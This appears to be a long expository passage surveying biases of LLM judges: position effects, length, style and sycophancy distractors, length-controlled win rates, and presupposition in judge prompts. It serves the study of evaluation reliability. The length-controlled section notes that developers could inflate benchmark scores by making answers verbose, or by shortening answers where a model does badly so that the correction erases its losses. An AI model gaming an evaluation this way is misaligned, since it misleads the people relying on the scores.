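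One study had AI judges score each answer with ten versions of a five-point list, five rotations of the ascending order and five of the descending order, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that responded only to the score descriptions would choose each position 20 percent of the time, whatever scores it gave. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the first option 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were close to even.

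The bias also depended on the length of the list. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. A printed "yes or no" is also a list of two options. Xu and colleagues measure the bias with *Cramér's V*, which ranges from 0 for no bias to 1 for the strongest possible. Their nine-option test used only two of the four datasets. On those two, Gemma-3-27B's score works out at about 0.15 with five options and was 0.220 with nine, an increase of about half. Its five-option score across all four datasets was lower, at 0.114, because it was less biased on the other two. A team that lengthens a rubric's list of scores to reduce ties may therefore be adding a position effect.

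Many rubrics also require several scores in one reply, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the criteria while keeping each one's scale fixed. The score for a criterion depended on its position in the list in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts barely changed with the order of the score list, still had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other.

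*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes alter an individual score. Five judges graded about 5,400 answers from 1 to 5, first with an ordinary ascending list and then with one feature changed. Depending on the dataset, reversing the list changed 20 to 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores and 32 to 46 percent of Qwen3-8B's. Most of GPT-4o's changes were by one point. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18 to 20 percent of GPT-4o's scores, although the descriptions kept their order and meaning. Using Roman numerals changed more than half of Qwen3-32B's scores on one dataset.

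Adding a reference answer labeled as worth 5 points had an even larger effect, changing 35 to 49 percent of scores. A good reference gives the judge information about the task, and the judges' agreement with human scores was at or near its highest with one, so this effect isn't bias in the same sense. References labeled 1 to 4 were more troubling, because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the answer the same score as the reference.

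These changes did not consistently make the scores worse. When GPT-4o's list ran from 5 down to 1, its rank correlation with human scores on the largest dataset rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on another dataset fell from 0.664 to 0.550. The conventional ascending list is not neutral, and a fifth or more of the individual scores can change even when the correlation stays stable.

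That matters most when only the top answer counts. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores from the ascending list alone. The top answer differed in 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these differences probably arise because averaging over ten lists breaks ties that a single list leaves. This would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still had a different top answer in 21 to 38 percent of prompts.

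### Remedies and their costs

**Averaging both orders** is the obvious remedy for comparisons. It doubles the number of calls, from 6 to 12 for a full tournament of four answers, and removes the bias completely if it is a constant added to the verdict. In the example above, it turns +1.2 and −0.4 into 0.8.

Averaging probabilities is less exact, as Cai and colleagues show. Their model uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Suppose answer X is ahead of Y by 1 on this scale, and the judge adds 2 to whichever answer comes first. X then wins with probability 95 percent when it comes first (log-odds of 3) and 27 percent when it comes second (log-odds of −1). The average is 61 percent, but X's probability of winning without the bias would be 73 percent. The average still puts the better answer ahead, so it is good enough for choosing a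 winner, but it understates the judge's preference.

Averaging can also distort a ranking built from many comparisons. If X is ahead of Y by 1 in log-odds and Y is ahead of Z by 1, X should be ahead of Z by 2. After averaging, the log-odds are 0.45 for X over Y, 0.45 for Y over Z, and 1.05 for X over Z, although the first two add up to only 0.90. No set of scores for X, Y and Z fits all three numbers, so a ranking model that assumes such scores exist will be slightly wrong.

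**Calling inconsistent verdicts ties** takes as many judge calls as averaging and discards more information. Suppose the preference *q* is 0.3 and the bias towards slot A, *b*, is 0.4. The verdicts are +0.7 and +0.1, so slot A wins both times and the rule records a tie. Averaging the two, with the sign of the second reversed, would recover the preference of 0.3. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule would turn at least 795 pairs of summaries into ties. It also makes judges hard to compare. Gondara and colleagues gave half a point for each inconsistent result in their final evaluation, and they warn that this pulls every win rate towards 50 percent, most of all for judges that are often inconsistent.

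*JudgeLM* (2023) rejects this rule as a compromise that doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before. Its alternative was to fine-tune a judge on extra copies of its training examples with the answers swapped and the correct result unchanged. This moves the extra computation from judging to training, so only teams that train their own judge can use it.

Forbidding ties would be a mistake, however. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often two answers are really equal. If 60 percent of forced verdicts favour X, the judge might prefer X in 60 percent of cases and Y in 40 percent. Or it might prefer X in 30 percent and Y in 20 percent, and have no preference in the other 50 percent, where it picks X 60 percent of the time when forced to choose.

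**Permuting the list** does for rubrics what swapping the two answers does for comparisons. Xu and colleagues compared ten readings with perfectly balanced orders, ten with random orders and ten with the same ascending order. Balanced orders correlated clearly better with human scores than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, with gains of up to 0.083. They were hardly better than random orders, so exact balance isn't worth much effort. Three different orders gave 70 percent of the available gain and five gave 87 percent, while reading the same order ten times gave only 8 percent.

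Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random orders, because in their experiments these tended to make scores less accurate. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding. Li, Dou and colleagues scored each answer only once, so a random order added noise, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over several orders, which cancelled most of the noise. A team that can score each answer only once should probably choose one clear order and keep it.

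Permuting the order of the criteria produced a clear gain in 6 of 12 cases, and even then the judges' average correlation with human scores stayed between about 0.26 and 0.51. Removing the order effect makes the scoring fairer across criteria, but it doesn't turn a mediocre judge into a good one. Scoring each criterion in its own prompt avoids the order effect altogether, but requires one call per criterion.

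Rewording the prompt takes much less computation, but it mostly failed to reduce the bias. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options, the strength of the bias fell by 1 percent. Asking for step-by-step checking reduced it by 8 percent, and writing the options as prose increased it by 21 percent. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third, the only substantial improvement. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference.

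**Statistical correction** estimates each judge's bias from the whole set of comparisons and subtracts it. Cai and colleagues model the log-odds that judge *k* prefers answer *i* to answer *j* as

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = s_{ki} - s_{kj} + a\,b_k$$

where *s* is the judge's score for each answer, *a* is +1 if answer *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is the judge's bias towards the first slot. In their data the items with scores are chatbots, each with many answers, which gives the model plenty of comparisons to learn from.

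The correction doesn't require every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. When we add the three log-odds, the scores cancel and leave 3*b*:

$$(s_X - s_Y + b) + (s_Y - s_Z + b) + (s_Z - s_X + b) = 3b$$

Other loops work too, as long as the order effects don't cancel out around the loop. So in principle, even the unbalanced tournament contained enough information to estimate the bias afterwards, if the bias was constant.

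Cai and colleagues tested the method on their five most order-sensitive judges, keeping only 5 percent of the swapped comparisons. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the corrected ranking remained stable. The corrected ranking also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that chose the option shown first 90 percent of the time.

This can save many calls, but it works only on rankings, not on individual verdicts. It also assumes that each judge has one constant bias, which the self-comparisons above contradict for DeepSeek and Qwen. In simulations where the bias varied from pair to pair, the error in the estimated bias rose from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below the 0.68 from assuming no bias. The method also cannot handle ties, so the researchers removed 7 to 11 percent of the judgments on each dataset.

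### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading the judge helps. On 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, swapping the order of the answers changed 32 percent of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7 to 14.7 percent from four MiniMax models. Verbosity bias, which they measured by adding the same harmless padding to answers, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts when the order was swapped (correlation −0.957).

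Part of that correlation is arithmetic. If a pair has one correct winner and the judge picks a different winner after the swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that often changes its verdict can't be very accurate. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, was also at the top of the MiniMax range, at 14.7 percent, so an upgrade can leave the position effect unchanged or make it slightly worse.

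Other results fit a general improvement with many exceptions. When Li, Dou and colleagues reversed the list, GPT-4o's scores changed less than Qwen3-8B's. Xu and colleagues found that the larger GPT-OSS model was less biased than the smaller one, but that Gemma-3-27B was more biased than Gemma-3-12B. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varied by model family, and warned that a remedy tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's. A team that changes its judge has to repeat the tests for both effects.

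Taking more votes from the same judge helps much less than using a better judge. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of votes from one to five, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because its errors were almost the same each time (the correlation between votes was at least 0.94). Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

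In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) looked for individual verdicts that a panel of judges is likely to get wrong. Their risk score combines sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers with two measures of uncertainty and disagreement. On Chatbot Arena, a panel of up to 17 judges disagreed with the human verdict in 34 percent of cases. In the half of cases rated least risky, the rate was 19.5 percent using their score and 22.2 percent using the best of four simpler methods. The swap contributes only part of the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helps on its own. In one case, every judge preferred answer A and the human preferred B. The vote alone would not have flagged this case, but the estimated sensitivity to swapping the answers was at the top of its range.

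## Length, confidence and flattery: comparisons against absolute scores

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the two answers removes its bias toward the first or second position. Its bias toward long or confident answers remains, because an answer is just as long and confident in either position.

Tripathi and colleagues call such a feature a *distractor*. It changes how an answer reads but not how well it meets the judge's stated criterion. Let *p*(*y*) be how well answer *y* meets the criterion, *R*(*y*) the judge's verdict on it, and *y<sub>f</sub>* the same answer with distractor *f* added. The judge is distracted if

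$$p(y) = p(y_f) \quad \text{but} \quad R(y) \neq R(y_f)$$

If the seasons answer began "There is no doubt whatsoever that the Earth's axis leans by about 23 degrees", it would sound more confident but be no more accurate. Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the criterion. For example, flattering the person who asked is irrelevant when the judge is scoring accuracy but relevant when it is scoring politeness.

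### Why a comparison might amplify distractors

A judge that sees one answer has little to go on except the criterion, while a judge that sees two can look for whatever differs most visibly between them. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an interviewer who has to choose between two engineers and picks the more fluent speaker. It cites psychological research in which people comparing complex options relied on a few superficial features.

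Their experiments used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of these, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but gave the fault too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

They also had judges write an analysis of each answer before comparing the two. GPT-4o-mini judged 68.7 percent of the pairs correctly when it wrote the analyses with both answers in view, and 78.1 percent when it wrote each analysis without seeing the other answer. GPT-3.5 improved from 37.6 to 54.2 percent, while GPT-4o stayed at 86.2 percent. Seeing the answers together seems to cause some of the errors, at least in weaker judges.

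### The pairwise-or-pointwise study

Tripathi and colleagues tested three distractors: assertiveness, wordiness and sycophancy (an overly agreeable or flattering tone). For wordiness, they asked for dense academic prose and technical vocabulary, so this distractor changes more than length.

The first of their two datasets has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. The second dataset is MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers combined the verdicts from both orders of each pair, so position should not explain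 the results.

On MT-Bench, the researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. If the rewritten answer won, they counted a flip. The table shows the average flip rates for the four judges.

| Distractor | Absolute scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
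| Wordiness | 9.25% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Flip rates were similar across judges. For wordiness, they ranged from 8 to 12 percent with absolute scores and from 31 to 39 percent with comparisons.

The formatting dataset also included pairs in which both answers followed all the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of these pairs, depending on the judge, while comparisons produced ties in only 2 to 7 percent. The paper describes its scores as probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie, so the tied scores presumably come from rounding.

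In a third test, the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and had the judges evaluate all six chatbots again. Those three rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, but the ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

### Robust or insensitive?

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that absolute scoring is more robust to distractors. But a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip and would tie every pair of equal answers, so it would get perfect results on both measures without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

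Real judges can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a judge's underlying scores for two answers are 5.1 and 4.9 on the seven-point scale, but it reports both as 5. If a confident tone raises the second answer's underlying score to 5.2, the comparison flips while the reported scores stay tied. If correcting a small error in the second answer raises its score by the same amount instead, the comparison also flips, this time correctly, and the reported scores still don't change. A low flip rate is therefore equally consistent with a judge that ignores tone and with a scale too coarse to show small changes of any kind.

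One part of the study addresses this objection. The researchers paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made the worse answer more assertive. The two large judges often chose the worse answer in comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two rules. Their absolute scores ranked the pairs about as accurately as they had before the change in tone. The scores must therefore have reflected some real differences in quality, with little effect from the tone. But a broken formatting rule is a clear fault that a program can detect, and many differences in quality are subtler. The test also covered only assertiveness, not wordiness or flattery.

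The ranking experiment is less reassuring because absolute scoring placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six chatbots, among the low-ranked ones, near LLaMA-13B. Even if that ranking is stable, it is too inaccurate to be of much use.

Surface features can also affect absolute scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that scores shifted substantially with the language of the answer, although judges still ranked good answers above bad ones in the same language. A shift like this cancels out when two answers being compared share the feature, but it causes errors when a program compares scores across languages or accepts every answer above a fixed threshold.

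Other studies disagree about whether comparisons find real differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. The models usually named a winner, although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan argues that forced choices can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts. Some verdicts were unstable, with an average of 13.6 percent going against the majority for the same pair. But the scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale for a better answer to score higher.

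By contrast, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that comparisons usually picked the better answer when separate scores had tied. In academic peer review, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparisons came from where absolute scores fell on the scale, not from ordering the papers better. The advantage disappeared after recalibration.

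Jeong and colleagues come closest to testing both possibilities, because they had the same judges use both formats on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and misleading pairs from LLMBar. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human verdicts.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
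| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparisons did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones, so neither format is better in general. With GPT-4o, comparing gained 17 points on ordinary pairs and lost 2 on misleading ones. However, the researchers used probability-weighted scores on LLMBar and the whole numbers the judge wrote on MT-Bench. Some of the advantage of comparisons on ordinary pairs may therefore come from ties that finer scores would have broken.

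A cleaner experiment would edit one set of answers in two ways. Some edits would make a real improvement, such as correcting July to January, and others would only add a distractor. The researchers would select edits of both kinds that move the judge's comparisons by the same amount, then measure how much each kind moves the same judge's absolute scores. If absolute scoring resists distractors, they should move the scores less than the real improvements do. If it is just less sensitive to all changes, both effects should shrink by the same proportion. The scores would have to be probability-weighted so that rounding couldn't hide small changes.

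The evidence on verbosity bias comes mostly from comparisons rather than absolute scores. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, catalogued twelve biases of AI judges but tested verbosity only in comparisons.

### Length-controlled win rates

Benchmarks that rely on comparisons can also try to correct for length afterwards. The best-known method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

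Developers could raise this number just by making their models more verbose. The baseline model won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise, and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

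$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \Big)$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between model *m* and baseline *b*. In the second, Δ*L* is how much longer the model's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of these length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a thousand extra words affect the verdict little more than a few hundred do. The third term accounts for instructions that are easier or harder for the baseline.

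They then set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and average the results. Suppose the quality term is −0.4, φ is 1, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the formula gives logistic(0.36), a 59 percent chance of winning. Without the length term it gives logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent, so the model's predicted advantage came from its answer's length.

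With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent between the concise and detailed versions. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places.

The correction can create new loopholes. A developer could shorten answers wherever the model does badly, so that the formula attributes the losses to length and removes them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by penalizing large values of φ, but a smaller loophole remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23 to 29 percent by changing only the length it asked the model for.

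*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs each model to write some answers about as long as the baseline's. If a model's answers are always longer, there is no data for estimating how good its shorter answers would be. After training, one model in that paper wrote answers that were 1,883 characters longer on average, and its corrected win rate seemed too high compared with its results on another benchmark.

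A more fundamental objection is that a longer answer may win because it is more complete. The formula estimates the effect of length partly from how a model's win probability changes between its shorter and longer answers. If the model's longer answers also tend to be more complete, the correction removes some real quality from the score along with the bias.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't settle how much of a preference for longer answers is bias when each answer has its own unknown quality. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* (leaving out position) are

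$$\theta_i - \theta_j + c\,(x_i - x_j)$$

where θ is quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration. If we add 1 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract 1 from *c*, all the predictions stay the same. An elaborated answer that wins by 1 could be better by 1, or it could be equally good and have an unfair advantage of 1. In 48 sets of real comparisons, the data contained no information about *c*, even after a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons. Any corrected ranking therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaboration is unrelated to quality. AlpacaEval's formula avoids the exact impossibility because it doesn't give every answer its own quality, but that is also an assumption.

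The results depend heavily on whether the assumption is true. In one test, judges had to find the five best of 30 answers, and the researchers had added elaboration at random. Correcting for this elaboration raised the share of the best answers that five cheaper judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Averaging over both orders didn't help at all. On SummEval, a collection of summaries in which people rated longer ones higher, the same correction lowered the share of the best found from 52 to 43 percent.

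The solution is to write the same content at two lengths. The two versions have the same quality, so any preference the judge shows between them is bias. A team that can't rewrite its answers can instead check whether the correction improves agreement with a few trusted verdicts. With ten or more of these, the check never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40, it switched on a helpful correction only 59 percent of the time.

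### Length and style in 2026

*Judging the Judges* measured verbosity bias with 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. It measured style bias by pairing plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter or plain one.

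| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting mattered more than length to these judges in most cases. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown only 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for every judge except GPT-4o, which suggests that most of the judges favored formatting more than its help to readers would justify. All five judges usually recognized useful length, preferring the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of cases when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it.

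Two other studies seem to contradict each other about GPT-4o-mini. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that it chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and the difference in length was 0.01, and none of the other 20 judges had a higher correlation. The second study used natural answers and didn't hold quality constant, so this correlation is hard to interpret. If longer answers are often better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, so values this close to zero are a little surprising. *Reliability without Validity* also warns against generalizing from its single comparison prompt.

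The type of padding also matters. GPT-4o-mini favored answers padded with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses, and marked answers down for obvious filler. A test that pads answers with clumsy filler could therefore miss the bias completely.

The newest judges in the study by Xu, Zeng and colleagues had little of this bias. The estimated *c* was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favoured terse answers (−0.50). The estimates for the strongest models come from only one to three sets of answers each. Even so, Tripathi and colleagues' results, which come from older open models, may overstate how often a current judge would flip its verdict.

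### Telling the judge to ignore style

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but this often fails. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, but they still favoured wordy answers in comparisons. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the strategies tested consistently reduced verbosity bias.

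Stricter instructions can overcorrect. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied answers with citation-like additions, such as source titles and sentence numbers. On one set of pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these additions 85.8 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Source labels had a much stronger effect than the same amount of other text, so length wasn't the main cause. Prompts that told the judges to ignore citations and treat such answers as ties nearly eliminated the preference.

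The researchers also tested the same prompts on 100 pairs with a real difference. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in the argument. Two people, judging independently, both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, Claude and GPT-5.5 chose it almost every time, so there was no bias to correct. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5 percent of the time and called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, Claude's rate fell to 11 percent and GPT-5.5's to 2 percent.

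A standard bias test would have missed this damage, because the judges rarely chose the worse answer and still recognized plainly wrong answers at least 93 percent of the time. They had stopped reporting moderate differences, which a coarse scale also fails to show.

A two-step method avoided most of the loss. The judge first rewrote each answer as a list of its conclusion, reasoning steps and missing support, without the citations, and then compared the lists. Commercial judges chose the better answer 97 to 100 percent of the time, at five to six times the cost of an ordinary comparison. Part of that success may come from the first step, since identifying missing support is already part of judging. Zhao and colleagues tested spurious and real differences with the same judges, but only in comparisons. If those judges also scored each answer separately, the results would provide much of the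 missing evidence on whether absolute scores resist distractors or just miss small differences.

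## Presupposition: what the question takes for granted

A presupposition affects a verdict through the question, whereas position, length and tone affect it through how the judge sees the answers. For example, a judge that has to name the most serious error in a correct answer may report one that doesn't exist.

### How to recognize a presupposition

In a classic example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's *On Referring* (1950), someone who says "The king of France is wise" takes for granted that France has a king but doesn't state it. The standard test in linguistics is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. Someone who says "The king of France is not wise" or asks "Is the king of France wise?" still takes for granted that there is a king, so his existence is a presupposition. His wisdom isn't, because the negated sentence denies it and the question leaves it open.

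The test also works on a judge's instructions. "Does the answer repeat its error about July?" presupposes an error, because both "yes" and "no" imply that there is one. "Does the answer contain an error about July?" doesn't, because "no" means there isn't one. Questions with "what" or "which" carry a slightly weaker presupposition. Every direct reply to "What is wrong with this answer?" names a fault, but the judge can still reject the assumption by saying "Nothing".

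Presupposition is easy to confuse with other ways of influencing a verdict. Reversing a question's polarity, from "Does this answer contain errors?" to "Is this answer free of errors?", adds no assumption. A *leading question* hints at the reply the questioner expects, as in "This answer contains an error, doesn't it?", but a judge can still fully deny the error by answering "no". The surrounding context can also influence the judge while the question itself stays neutral, for example through a note that another reviewer gave a low score.

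The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that presuppositions can change what witnesses report. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), she showed 150 students a film of a car accident and asked half of them how fast the car was going when it passed "the barn", though the film had no barn. A week later, 17.3 percent of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7 percent of those whose question hadn't mentioned it. In *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), Loftus and Zanni varied only the article in the question. Witnesses asked whether they had seen "the" broken headlight said "I don't know" less often than those asked about "a" broken headlight, and more often reported things that had never appeared. Unlike these witnesses, though, an AI judge can check the answer in front of it instead of relying on memory.

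### What each format takes for granted

| Format | Typical wording | What it takes for granted | Wording that assumes less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open critique | What is wrong with this answer? | The answer has a fault | Assess this answer. If you find no fault, say so. |
| Pairwise preference | Which answer is better? | One answer is better | Is either answer better, or are they equally good? |
| Absolute scoring | How serious are the errors, from 1 to 5? | The answer has errors | Rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 5. |
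| Rubric grading | Does the answer correctly give July as the closest month? | July is correct, and the month matters | Which month does the answer give, and is it correct? |
| Grading against a reference | Does the answer agree with the correct answer below? | The reference is correct | Do the two answers agree? If not, which is right? |
| Yes/no verification | Does the answer repeat its error? | The answer has an error | Does the answer contain an error? |
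| Probability elicitation | How likely is the error to mislead a reader? | The answer has an error | How likely is it that the answer contains an error? |

Yes/no questions and requests for a probability can assume very little, but the table shows that a single word can easily make them assume more. The usual remedy is to ask about the assumption first, as in "Does the answer contain an error? If so, which is the most serious?"

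The remedy for comparisons is to allow a tie, but judges in the experiments on distractors rarely declared one, even when both answers followed all the rules.

Rubrics are harder to fix because part of the assumption is in the scoring, outside the question. Suppose a rubric's writer believes that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July and awards points for saying so. Removing the word "correctly" from the criterion makes it a neutral question about what the answer says, but the program still adds the points. The original seasons answer then beats the corrected copy, and a judge that can reply only True or False cannot report the error.

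### Evidence from models that answer questions

Most experiments on false presuppositions test whether a model notices them when it answers a question. A judge evaluates answers instead, usually with a much more structured prompt.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, put falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model, in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the falsehood persisted in 18 of the 25 replies. It persisted in only four when the prompt appealed to a consensus, three when the prompt cited a made-up source, three when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise, and one when the prompt asked a leading question. The model could correct most of the same falsehoods in the other versions, and the researchers found traces of the right name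 in its internal activations in all 18 cases, so it wasn't simply ignorant.

The paper says that it changed only how the falsehood was asserted, but the presupposed version also asked about something else (London's population), while the others asked for the fact itself. The model may have ignored the false capital because it didn't matter for the population. A cleaner test would state openly that London is the capital of France and then ask for its population. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), which placed 300 false premises inside ordinary task requests, also reports that such requests suppress corrections. For judges, the presupposition and the change of question usually occur together, because a question that presupposes a fault asks which fault it is rather than whether there is one.

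In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) varied how strongly a query took a claim for granted. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims on average and 37 to 70 percent at the strongest level. Some of that increase may have come from the task, since asking for a supporting article tells the model to argue one side.

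Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points, but it didn't always help the model tell true claims from false ones. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 54.7 to 67.2 percent on false claims but fell from 76.8 to 69.8 percent on true ones, so part of the change was that it rejected claims more often, whether or not they were true. A test of a judge's resistance to false presuppositions should therefore also include true ones.

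Some work on "presupposition" is about leading questions. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. For a legal case that belongs under "courts", one version asks "Is this a courts question?" and another "Is this a consumer question?" Other versions add a negation or a premise that favours one category. The paper describes the bare questions as presupposing a conclusion, but they fail the standard test, which is that a presupposition still holds when the answer is "no". Answering "no" to these questions rejects the category.

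Kim and colleagues report that nine open models could have strong average accuracy but almost no robustness across the versions of a case. Their strictest measure counts a case only if the model gets every version right. Each case with yes/no questions has at least 54 versions, so a model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass at most about 6 percent of these cases. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the wording steered the model.

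*More or Less Wrong* shows the steering more directly, because it records the direction of each error. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) had six models compare two quantities in 300 simple math scenarios. With neutral wording, the models rarely answered "equal" when it was wrong. When the prompt included the word "equal", one model gave that answer in up to 94 percent of the cases where another answer was correct. Letting the models reason first reduced these errors. The question "Is answer A better than answer B?" could steer a judge in the same way, even though it presupposes nothing.

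Models catch many more bad premises when instructed to look for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in 1,200 math problems. One problem, for example, gives the share of German books in a library as 10 percent and later as 20 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out 4.0 percent of the planted errors unprompted and 74.2 percent when told to check for them. GPT-4o improved from 11.0 to 57.4 percent. Without that instruction, the best of the 15 models, DeepSeek-V3, found 40.5 percent.

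One group of these problems is close to judging: the model sees a flawed solution and then gets a related question that doesn't concern the flaw, much as a rubric might ask about the Earth's axis but not about July. The researchers included the instruction to check only when the problem was flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make a model claim to find errors in a sound problem. That is what matters for a judge that grades mostly good answers.

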